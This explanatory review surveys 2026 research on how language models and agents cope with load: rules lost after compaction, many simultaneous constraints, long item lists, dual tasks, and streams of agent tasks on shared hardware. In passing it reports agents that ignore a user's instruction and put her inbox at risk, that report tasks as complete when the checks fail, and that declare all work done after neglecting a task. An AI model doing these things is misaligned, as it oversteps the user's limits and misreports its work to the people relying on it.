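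Chen's method requires someone or something to pick out the rules first. For this, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained more than 90% of the inserted instructions in all three settings. With the list added to the summary, a model chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of two-option questions. With only the summary, it did so in about 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A list like this also needs a way to remove rules that the user later withdraws.

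In Claude Code, a user can write a rule in the project's main instruction file, which the harness rereads from disk after compaction. Anthropic advises this for any instruction that has to last, but the model may still not follow the file. Permission settings apply whatever the model decides, and so do hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed points such as before a tool call. A setting that required Yue's approval for every deletion would have protected her inbox regardless of what the summary contained.

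Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. It can block a delete command or an email to an address outside the company, but it can't easily check whether an implementation is original or whether an agent has stayed within the spirit of a request. Rules that are hard to check this way have to stay in the context as text, where the agent may still ignore them.

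## Many instructions, many items or a second task in one request

Keeping a rule in the context helps only if the model can follow it along with everything else in the request. People also do worse when they have to do several things at once, and psychologists have measured this for decades. Researchers who test models have borrowed some of psychology's methods and much of its vocabulary, such as "cognitive load" and "working memory".

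### How psychologists measure interference

In a classic experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then sees a letter and presses the matching key. People respond to the letter at their usual speed if it appears a second after the tone, but noticeably more slowly if it appears a tenth of a second after. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler explained it by a bottleneck in choosing responses. People can see the letter while they are still dealing with the tone, but they can choose only one response at a time, so they can't choose the key until they have chosen their answer to the tone.

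Some pairs of tasks interfere with each other far more than others, which a single bottleneck doesn't explain. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, this is because reading and driving both need vision. In this theory, two tasks interfere more when they need more of the same resources, such as sight or hearing, verbal or spatial thinking, and perception or action.

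People can also hold only a few things in mind at once. George Miller put the limit at about seven meaningful units in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later lowered it to about four (Kutomanov, *Instruction Capacity*, 2026).

A person may keep performing well by trying harder, so psychologists also ask people about their workload. In the widely used NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Studies of AI models, by contrast, mostly measure accuracy.

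A dual-task experiment compares how well people do two tasks separately and together. If they do worse on either task when they combine them, the tasks interfere, which suggests that both need something in limited supply. To draw this inference, the experimenter has to score both tasks, because someone who does well on the first may have neglected the second. The experimenter also has to check that the drop comes from doing the second task rather than from seeing or hearing its material.

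### Following many instructions at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation benchmark. For each prompt, the model must write a short text that meets 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. For example, a text about renewable energy might need exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks every constraint.

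GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints in fewer than half of the prompts with seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would meet seven at once $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the time. Such multiplication alone may not explain GPT-5.5's result, because the model met a constraint given on its own 98.4% of the time. The table compares two predictions of how often GPT-5.5 would meet all seven, both of which assume independent failures.

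| Constraints in the prompt | Share of constraints that GPT-5.5 met | Predicted joint success from the rate for a single constraint | Predicted joint success from the rate at this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94% | 67% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 91% | 40% |
| 7 | 83.8% | 89% | 29% |
| 12 | 53.0% | 82% | 0.05% |

Under the independence baseline (third column), GPT-5.5 would satisfy 89% of the seven-constraint prompts. It actually satisfied fewer than half, so most of the shortfall comes from a lower success rate on each constraint.

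GPT-5.5 still met every constraint in at least half of the six-constraint prompts. Its success rate on individual constraints in those prompts would predict 40% if failures were independent, so its failures tend to occur in the same answers. Refusals could contribute, because a refusal usually fails many constraints at once.

Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, each added constraint multiplied the average success rate per constraint by about 0.92, so individual constraints became harder to meet as their number grew. Vasileva nevertheless concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, not interference, because failures on different constraints were almost uncorrelated. The average correlation was 0.067, and the strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But this only shows that constraints in the same prompt fail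 nearly independently. All of them can still be harder to meet in a prompt with seven constraints than alone.

Vasileva also reports that models beat an independence prediction by 26 points on prompts with one constraint. The prediction for such a prompt is just that constraint's average success rate over all prompts, and it was too low because most of those prompts contained several constraints. The gap is further evidence that a constraint is easier to meet alone.

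An older result has the same pattern. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4o followed a single formatting instruction 94% of the time, but when given ten instructions at once, it followed each one 85% of the time. If success on each instruction were independent, a 94% rate would give a 54% chance of following all ten. The 85% rate gives a 20% chance, close to the 21% that the researchers observed.

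How much success falls also depends on the type of constraint. Vasileva found that the models, on average, avoided a given word 98% of the time when this was the only constraint and 90% of the time over the whole benchmark. Their success at writing an exact number of sentences fell from 100% to 54%.

Part of the decline comes from the test setup. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, and some used much of that on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept its joint success above half for up to four constraints instead of two. If prompts with more constraints require more reasoning, a fixed limit exaggerates the effect of load.

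Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. A second pass in which the model checked and revised its answer raised joint success by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7. In a test on three other models, five attempts per prompt raised the chance of at least one full success by up to 24 points. This was less than half the gain expected if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time.

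### Overloaded model or harder task

Constraints on a shared text can make each other harder to satisfy. Writing a text of exactly 50 words is harder if no word may appear twice and each sentence must be longer than the last. Vasileva removed contradictory combinations, but the remaining constraints can still restrict each other. A lower success rate per constraint may therefore mean that the task has become harder, not that the model is less able to keep track of its instructions.

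Kutomanov raises this objection against most studies of many instructions. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a rule limiting lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when combined with five other code style rules. Such data don't show how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model.

Kutomanov's solution is a task in which the instructions can't affect each other. The prompt contains a stream of unrelated words and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and the model has to rewrite the stream with every "lake" replaced by "stone". Each rule applies to a different word, and no replacement triggers another rule. A program checks every place where a replacement should occur, so one prompt can provide hundreds of separate observations. The program also records each word's position in the text and its rule's position in the list,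 so a statistical model can separate the effect of the number of rules from the effect of text length.

Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, in 2,958 requests with 642,430 replacements. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. More rules led to more errors even though no rule made another harder to follow, so this is stronger evidence of a load effect than the writing tests. A longer list of rules also adds similar text that competes for the model's attention, so the errors may have the same cause as some of the losses in long contexts. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and it is unknown how many rules a current model could handle.

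IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, tested models with up to 500 instructions, each naming a word to include in a business report. According to Kutomanov's review, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words at 500 instructions, and most errors were omissions. Some reasoning models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others got steadily worse from the start. All the words had to fit into one coherent report, so IFScale has the same weakness as the other writing tests.

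### Many items to judge

A user may also give a model one simple instruction and a long list of items to apply it to. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models up to 2,000 items in one prompt and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive film reviews. The seven other tasks included identifying languages and adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers used only items that all 16 models had got right when given one at a time.

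The models lost a little accuracy with 20 to 100 items and much more above 200. With 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time. This looks dramatic, but a model that judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time gets all 2,000 right only 14% of the time ($0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14$). A low score on exact totals therefore doesn't show that the model judged individual items less accurately in a long list. (Two opposite errors can cancel out in a total, and a model can also judge every item correctly and add up wrongly.)

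Better evidence comes from a second version of the test, in which 12 of the models had to list their answer for each item before giving the total. In the runs it failed, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong. Even if all those runs had 2,000 items, that would be an error rate of about 6% on items the model had got right when it saw them alone, which is a real load effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only five or six wrong items per failed run, which a small constant error rate might explain.

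The test setup also contributed to the failures. Models could write at most 20,000 tokens, which for 2,000 items leaves ten tokens per item, including the answer. The scoring program failed to read nearly 30% of the outputs at that size, and a larger limit might have prevented some of these failures.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the number of items matters more than the length of the context. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with length. They then padded each item with repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens. The padding made little difference when the number of items was fixed.

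The padding result supports their claim, but the padding was repeated sentences, the kind of filler that even small models easily ignored in Liu's experiments. The comparison is also biased towards showing a larger effect from the number of items than from padding, because each added item is another chance to get the total wrong and padding is not.

An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov also reviews, is stronger evidence that the number of items matters. A model read a stream of updates to several named values and had to report the latest value of each. With the input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. A small, constant error rate per name could not compound into such a large drop.

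Users often get no warning that a list is too long. In the version with answers for each item, models left out items in 171 of 4,620 runs and suggested processing the list in batches in only 27 of those. Chen and colleagues did not test whether batches help. If a model judges items less accurately in long lists, shorter lists should raise its accuracy per item. But if its error rate per item is the same at any list length, batches won't make a perfect result more likely. An agent can at least avoid addition mistakes by having a program count the answers.

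### Doing a second task alongside the first

The closest equivalent of a human dual-task experiment gives a model a second job unrelated to the first. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) did this with a benchmark, CogLoadBench, and five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contains several short problems, and the model has to answer only the one whose question is repeated at the end. The problems are maths word problems, chains of transformations that the model has to trace back to their start, or analogies with a hidden rule.

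The model also had to do one of three second tasks: remember the words TIGER, RED and JULY, count how often "the" appeared in the prompt, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing any working. It reported the result along with its main answer.

| Main task | No second task | Remembering three words | Counting "the" | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
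| Chains of transformations | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Counting lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 6 points, and remembering three words did not change it. Some other ways of making a prompt harder to read reduce accuracy much more. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the lines of the maths problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt still contained all the information.

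The table gives accuracy only for the main task, so it doesn't show how well the models did the second one. A model that guessed the count might lose nothing on the maths. The experiment also had no condition in which the model saw the second task but did not have to do it, so the 6-point difference could come from the additional instruction in the prompt and not from the counting.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, included this control and tested people as well as models. They mixed the words of a sentence with the parts of an addition problem, so a prompt might begin "The 5 cocktail + blended 6". Participants ignored the sum in one condition and solved it in another. In both, they then answered a question about the sentence, such as whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. The researchers excluded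 trials with a wrong sum, so nobody could do better by neglecting the arithmetic.

Some of the sentences described something implausible, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People understood 92% of these without numbers, 84% with numbers to ignore and 75% when they also had to solve the sums. Seeing the numbers lowered comprehension by 8 points, and doing the arithmetic lowered it by about as much again. Only 14 people remained after exclusions, too few for the researchers to run a statistical test.

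Three of the seven models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) also had more trouble with many of the implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. The other four (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) generally did worse when numbers were added to the text, and having to solve the sums made no significant further difference. The second task seems to have affected these four mainly by adding distracting text.

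### Formatting rules with other work added

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether extra work makes models break a formatting rule. Each of 90 prompts contained a task and a rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters, and Mittal added further tasks at the end. With nothing added, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3) followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. This fell to 78% to 84% with one maths problem added and 67% to 72% with five.

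Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points when Mittal added one maths problem, though each type of rule had only six prompts. Compliance with bans on commas or certain words fell little. Mittal compares this to human prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. A ban applies to every word as the model writes it, but a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of other words.

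A simpler explanation may be the way responses are scored. Suppose a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase, then adds a maths problem. A model might end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. Many users would accept this, but Mittal's program checks the whole response and would count it as a failure. Rules about the number of bullet points or the format of the whole answer are ambiguous in the same way.

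Mittal also reports that a reminder raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. But the prompts with the reminder left out the essay or other original task and contained only the rule and the added problems. The model had less to do, and it was clear what the rule applied to. This probably explains part of the improvement and why compliance was often higher than when no problems were added. Kutomanov's review describes a more direct test of reminders, MMMT-IF, in which models had to follow requirements from earlier turns of a conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 points on average.

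Formatting rules also affected the added tasks. Adding a rule lowered accuracy on single maths problems by 3 to 11 points across the three models, but made almost no difference on simple factual questions. The largest reported drop, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini on maths, doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone, because it compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule.

### How far the comparison with people goes

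Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, argues that models fail when irrelevant text and leftovers from earlier tasks overburden their effective "working memory". The evidence is thin. Two of the five models scored zero without added load, so load could not lower their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of questions correctly without irrelevant text and did worse as the amount of it grew, but that is ordinary context rot and doesn't require a theory of working memory. Adapala also cites critics who consider human cognitive load theory hard to falsify because it can explain almost any result after the fact.

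Vasileva notes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, close to the limits that Miller and Cowan found in people, but doesn't claim a shared mechanism. The similarity looks like a coincidence, because it depends on choosing 50% joint success as the threshold, and most of the 15 models fell below that at two or three constraints. The numbers are far higher on other tests. GPT-4o mini could apply 37 replacement rules with 95% accuracy, and the best model on IFScale included about 340 of 500 words. Cowan's estimate for people, by contrast, stays between three and five.

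The shape of the curves is no better evidence, because any system that has to get many things right will succeed less often as the number grows, whether it is a person, a model or a production line.

Models also lack the bottleneck that Pashler proposed, in which a person choosing one response has to delay the next. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, without delaying one choice until it has made another. It writes its output one token at a time, so a model that reasons in writing works through two tasks in sequence. But this mainly means that it uses more tokens, which a developer can allow.

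If different kinds of load used up one limited resource, they might leave a common trace inside the model. Gupta and colleagues looked for one by training a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was a high-load or a low-load version of the same problem. The classifier detected second tasks almost perfectly when its training included them, but did little better than chance when they were left out. It still recognised added problems well when those were left out. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the kinds of load they tested don't share a single signature. The classifier may have missed a common trace, but the result doesn't support the idea of a single resource. They also note that nobody has yet run a matched experiment with people on their tasks.

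A model doesn't get tired as a person does, because its parameters stay the same between calls and one call can pass only text or files to the next. If an agent does worse late in a session, the cause must be in the context, the files or the work itself, and a break won't help. A model that sorts 2,000 reviews in batches of 20, starting each batch with a fresh context, should be as accurate on the last batch as on the first.

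## Several tasks at once on one machine

A user may also hand an agent several unrelated jobs and leave it to organise them. The agent has to decide when to start each job, and the jobs compete for its time and for the computer's memory and files. It could fail many of them by starting them too late or never, even if it is no worse at the work itself.

### A stream of tasks with a time limit

Zhu and colleagues tested this in AOS-Bench, with tasks such as building software, processing data and fixing bugs. The tasks arrive while the agent is working. The agent can look at the queue at any time and claims a task by marking it as taken. It can choose to do one task at a time, run several side by side or, if the harness allows, start subagents. Everything happens in one workspace with 4 processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. After the run, a program scores every task, including those the agent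 never claimed, and gives partial credit on some.

Each of the ten medium sets has ten tasks that arrive within 20 minutes, and a run can last up to 150 minutes. Each of the five heavy sets has 20 tasks that arrive within an hour, and a run can last up to four hours. Nearly every system attempted each set three times. For the isolated reference, each system did the same tasks one at a time, with the whole machine to itself.

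| System | 10 tasks: alone | In the stream | Change | 20 tasks: alone | In the stream | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | −1.8 | 75.5% | 62.5% | −13.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | −6.3 | 65.3% | 46.0% | −19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | −14.5 | 71.0% | 52.9% | −18.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | −21.1 | 60.1% | 44.4% | −15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | −25.1 | 58.1% | 35.4% | −22.7 |

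With 20 tasks, all five systems lost 13 to 23 points. With ten, the losses ranged from 1.8 to 25.1 points, and the losses for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 could be due to chance. Single-task scores were a poor predictor of scores with ten tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 were less than a point apart on single tasks, but 14 points apart when ten tasks arrived together.

Every system still completed more correct work per minute in the stream than one task at a time. The gain was 1.5 to 2.2 times with ten tasks. With 20 tasks, it ranged from almost nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.5 times for GLM-5.3.

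### Where the losses arise

Zhu and colleagues split the losses with 20 tasks by how each task ended. Claude Opus 5 lost 7.3 of its 13.0 points on tasks that it had not finished at the time limit or that it finished after using too much memory. For the other four systems, these two kinds of task and the ones they never claimed cost 16.4 to 25.6 points, which is most of each system's loss or more than all of it. (It can be more than all because these systems scored slightly higher on the tasks they finished normally than they had on the same tasks alone.)

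| System, with 20 tasks | Tasks never claimed | Claimed but not reported finished | Runs that exceeded the memory allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15.3% | 17.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.0% | 16.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The agents also submitted a lot of wrong work. About 21% of the tasks GLM-5.3 reported as complete in the heavy stream failed the check. But GLM-5.3 also fails many of these tasks when it has no other tasks, so these failures add little to the difference between the two conditions. Across the five systems, normally completed tasks contributed at most 1.3 points to the loss.

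This split probably makes the results on finished tasks look slightly better than they should. An agent struggling with a task is more likely to still be working on it when time runs out, so some of the unfinished tasks would have failed even with more time.

The points lost to memory overuse partly reflect a scoring rule. The containers did not enforce the 8 GiB memory allocation, but once a run exceeded it, every task completed afterwards scored zero, even if the result was correct. Without this rule, Claude Opus 5 would have fully solved about 68% of the heavy tasks instead of 60%, so the rule may account for more than half of its 13-point loss. On a machine with an enforced limit, the operating system might have stopped one program, and the agent could have run it again.

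### How much of the loss is a shortage of time

The time limit is a more basic problem for the comparison. Claude Opus 5 needed 213 minutes on average to do the ten medium tasks one by one, and GLM-5.3 needed 360, but the stream allowed only 150. An agent that did the tasks one at a time would therefore leave some unfinished, however well it worked.

A rough estimate of what such an agent would score is

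$$\text{score alone} \times \frac{\text{time limit}}{\text{total time for the tasks one by one}},$$

or simply the score alone if the tasks fit within the limit.

| System | 10 tasks: time one by one (limit 150 min) | Estimated serial score | Stream score | 20 tasks: time one by one (limit 240 min) | Estimated serial score | Stream score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 213 min | 57% | 79.7% | 401 min | 45% | 62.5% |
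| Kimi-K3 | 295 min | 38% | 68.1% | 541 min | 29% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 min | 85% | 70.9% | 246 min | 69% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 360 min | 31% | 53.9% | 722 min | 20% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 321 min | 37% | 54.4% | 600 min | 23% | 35.4% |

Zhu and colleagues did run GLM-5.3 serially, and it scored 39.5% with ten tasks and 28.6% with 20, so the estimates for that model are about eight points too low. Even so, four of the five systems clearly did better than they could have by doing the tasks one at a time. Their "losses" show that they could not fit all the work into the time, not that they worked worse because other tasks were waiting.

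The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed only 129 minutes for the ten tasks, so it could have done them one after another and scored about 85%. It would have had less time to spare than that figure suggests, because the 129 minutes leave out a few tasks that the researchers excluded from scoring. In the stream it scored 14.5 points lower, but its runs lasted only 64 minutes on average, so lack of time can't be the main reason for the drop.

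About half of this loss, 6.8 points, came from tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed. Much of that half probably comes from a flaw in the benchmark rather than from interference by the other tasks. Three of the tasks require the agent to write its answer to the same file, and five of the ten medium sets contain two of them. The checks run only at the end, when the file can hold only one answer, so the two tasks can never both pass, and they never did in 75 runs. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowers every system's medium score by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, depending on the system.

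Even the smallest of these corrections would make Claude Opus 5's results slightly better in the medium stream than alone, and could remove most of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on completed tasks. The heavy sets contain no such pairs, and the systems lost almost nothing on the tasks they completed there. So AOS-Bench offers little evidence that a queue of other work makes an agent worse at the task it is working on. The rest of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss in the medium stream must come from tasks it gave up on, left unfinished or never claimed, though it apparently had time left.

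### Four ways to schedule the same model

Zhu and colleagues tested how much scheduling matters by having GLM-5.3 work through the streams under four policies. In two, a simple program started tasks in order of arrival, with a limit of one unfinished task at a time under one policy and two under the other. In the remaining two, the agent managed the queue itself, either with or without a file of advice on resources and accepting new tasks.

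| Policy | 10 tasks: score | Tasks claimed | 20 tasks: score | Tasks claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 39.5% | 51.7% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Two tasks at a time | 56.6% | 80.1% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Agent decides | 53.9% | 75.9% | 44.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent decides, with advice | 60.2% | 81.2% | 39.2% | 86.1% |

Working on one task at a time was clearly the worst policy. The fixed limit of two came within four points of the best policy in both settings, although the program that enforced it had no information about the tasks. Advice led the agent to claim more tasks, but its score rose in the medium setting and fell by five points in the heavy one. There were only ten medium sets and five heavy ones, so differences of a few points among the better policies may well be due to chance.

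Zhu and colleagues conclude that dynamic management has no measurable advantage over a fixed limit. That holds for GLM-5.3, which manages tasks erratically, but nobody has compared Claude Opus 5's own scheduling with a fixed limit. In the heavy runs, Claude Opus 5 claimed every task and had between 6 and 19 open at its busiest.

The agents had processing power to spare. Under every policy, the median use of the four cores stayed below 30% while tasks waited, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Running two tasks at once fills some of that time, but running many can exhaust the memory. When all 20 tasks arrived at once, GLM-5.3 claimed them sooner but scored 29.9%, compared with 44.4% when they arrived over an hour. It exceeded the memory allocation in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 2 when arrivals were spread out, and lost credit for whatever it finished afterwards.

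In the heavy setting, giving the serial policy ten hours instead of four closed only 26% of its gap to the agent's own scheduling, which puts its score at about 33%. Ten hours should have been enough for most of the tasks. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the single runs lasted at most 90 minutes, whereas a task in the stream could run longer and delay every task after it.

### Agents that stop taking new tasks

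Zhu and colleagues also built one set of 30 tasks, which each system attempted three times with a six-hour limit. With identical inputs, Kimi-K3 reported 30 tasks complete in its first run, 6 in its second and 30 in its third. In the second run it worked on only one task at a time. Claude Opus 5 completed 88 of the 90 tasks across its three runs. GLM-5.3 completed 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 5, though both had scored 63.6% when given the same tasks one at a time.

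GLM-5.3 was just as erratic with 20 tasks. On one set it claimed 20 tasks in one run and 8 in each of the others, and on another set it claimed 20, 10 and 5. It claimed all the tasks in nine of the 15 heavy runs and scored 51% on average, not far below its 60% on single tasks. In the other six it claimed 5 to 10 tasks and scored 35%, so an average over all 15 runs describes none of them well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, never held more than three tasks at once in any heavy run.

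In each of the six bad GLM-5.3 runs, the agent issued 145 to 281 commands but called the tool for taking in tasks only 12 to 17 times. It kept working on the tasks it had and seldom checked the queue for new ones. Two of the six runs ended with a message that mentioned compaction. Compaction could cause this behaviour if the summary described the current task in detail but dropped the instruction to keep checking for new ones. Two runs are not enough to show that this happened.

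An agent can also neglect waiting requests because a single turn takes too long. Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, sent streams of 20 tasks to agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each stream had three coding jobs and 17 short errands, such as looking something up or updating an app. One version of the agent, which could start subagents but had no instruction to do so, completed 58 of 60 tasks when a request arrived about every 30 seconds and 40 of 60 when one arrived every 12 seconds.

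Of the 20 failures at the faster rate, 17 came from one stream. In that stream, the agent spent more than 12 minutes in a single turn, finishing all three coding jobs while every errand waited. The drop from 97% to 67% therefore comes mostly from one bad decision in one of three streams, and is weak evidence of how often this happens. Versions that ran tasks in separate contexts from the start completed up to 95% of them at the faster rate.

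### What else differs in the stream

The stream in AOS-Bench differs from the single-task setting in more than the number of pending tasks. An agent given a single task sees only that task, while the stream's prompt adds an instruction to complete as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible. That instruction could lower the quality of the work by itself. In the stream, the agent also has to operate the queue.

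Shared files can raise scores as well as lower them. Some heavy sets contain several versions of the same task, and a file the agent makes for one may satisfy the check for another. On tasks that had another version in the same set, systems ranged from gaining 7 points to losing 16. On tasks that didn't, every system lost between 15 and 26 points. The repeated tasks may also differ from the rest in other ways, but Zhu and colleagues think the true losses in the heavy setting are, if anything, larger than the headline figures.

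They also report that the losses grow by 2.3 to 11.1 points if they drop the tasks on which a system scored zero in isolation. This exaggerates the effect of the stream, because dropping tasks with unlucky results and keeping those with lucky ones makes the isolated reference score too high. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time, for example, will fail three attempts in a row about half the time.

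The tasks have no deadlines or priorities, and none depends on another. The agent receives them strictly in order of arrival, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would choose the right task to do next, which is the main question in most research on scheduling. The medium and heavy settings also contain different but overlapping sets of tasks, so the difference in their results isn't purely an effect of having more to do.

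### Shared hardware without a shared agent

Tasks can compete for hardware even when each has its own agent and workspace. *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 60 tasks with one, two, four or eight in progress at a time. A program started each task in a separate container, so the agents could not confuse the tasks or forget any of them.

On a PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, agents using a model that ran on the PC itself (Qwen3.8-27B) solved 35 tasks one at a time and 12 with eight in progress. Agents using a cloud model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) solved 50 tasks one at a time and 48 with eight in progress. Repeated runs differed by up to six tasks, so the local model's drop of 23 is far too large to be chance, but the cloud model's drop of two is within the variation between runs.

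The local model failed because all running requests share one pool of memory for their contexts. When the pool is full, a request can fail even though its own context is well within the window. With eight tasks running at once, 32 of the 60 failed this way. On a second computer, with more memory but slower processing, the number of solved tasks fell from 31 to 22. No request ran out of memory there, but 20 tasks reached their two-hour limit.

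This is a real load effect, since the tasks, model and prompts were the same. It has nothing to do with divided attention, though, and a user could avoid it with a larger machine or a lower limit on simultaneous tasks. Whether the extra speed is worth the extra failures depends on the work. The PC got through all 60 tasks in 2.6 hours instead of 16.7 and solved 4.6 tasks an hour instead of 2.1, but it left 48 unsolved instead of 25.

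### Switching tasks while results are pending

A tool may take a while to return a result, and an agent can work on another task in the meantime. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 712 sets of two or three short tasks, such as renaming a file or buying shares. Each task takes several tool calls in a fixed order. The model makes one call per turn, and the result normally arrives one turn late. Ideally the model looks up a share price, creates a folder for the other task while it waits, and then returns to the shares.

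Shi and colleagues describe three typical errors:

- **Continuing too early.** A model asked for a company's ticker symbol and, before the answer came, looked up the price of "ATGL". The real symbol was "ALPH".
- **Confusing the tasks.** A model opened a folder, which was the right step for its file task, but labelled the call as part of its share purchase.
- **Neglecting a task.** With three tasks to do, a model alternated between two of them and then declared everything complete. This was more common in small models and with three tasks.

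GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier. It completed 67% of the individual tasks but only 38% of the sets. Most of that gap is expected, because completing a set requires completing every task in it. If each task independently had a 67% chance of success, GPT-4.1 would complete 45% of the pairs ($0.67^2$) and 30% of the triples ($0.67^3$). It completed slightly more, 49% of the pairs and 32% of the triples.

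However, GPT-4.1 achieved the 67% with two or three tasks in progress, so interference may already have lowered it. Comparing pairs with triples gives some idea of whether it did. Completing 49% of pairs requires a success rate of about 70% per task, and completing 32% of triples requires about 69%, so a third task made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's success on each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results imply 65% in both cases. Qwen3-8B's rate falls from 45% to 37%, so the small model does seem to do worse on each task when it has a third to track. For the stronger models, multiplying the per-task success rates is enough to explain the nonlinear growth in difficulty that Shi and colleagues describe.

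Late results, on the other hand, do lower success. For four models, Shi and colleagues also ran the sets with immediate results, which changes nothing except the delay. These are the shares of sets that each model completed:

| Model | Immediate results | Results one turn late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 5% |

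Delaying the results by two turns lowered GPT-4.1's score from 38% to 26%, though Qwen-Max's rose from 26% to 31%. The instructions may cause part of the harm. The example prompt from Shi and colleagues requires the model to call a function on every turn unless all tasks are complete, with no option to wait. A model that has only one task left, or two tasks with results still to come, has nothing useful to do and may guess.

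These models are old, and the usual agent loop avoids the problem by waiting for each tool to finish before it calls the model again. The problem remains when an agent starts a long job in the background or delegates work. In *Async-RBench* (2026), nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks when subagents' results arrived one by one and 29.7% when the results arrived together.

### One task's rules applied to another

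When tasks share a context, an agent can also apply one task's instructions to another. In one group of tests by Tian and colleagues, the agent was changing some code when the user asked for a report on the work and added that the agent should not modify the code. The user meant this only for the report. An agent that handled everything in one session passed 4 of these 12 tests, and it often failed because it applied the restriction to the coding task as well. With a separate context for each task, it passed 11. Twelve tests are few, but the difference is large, and an agent with a single task could not make this error.

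The harm from interleaving was less clear for pairs of coding tasks that touched the same parts of a program. The single-session agent got both tasks right in 9 of 10 pairs when it worked without interruption, and in 7 of 10 when the tasks were interleaved.

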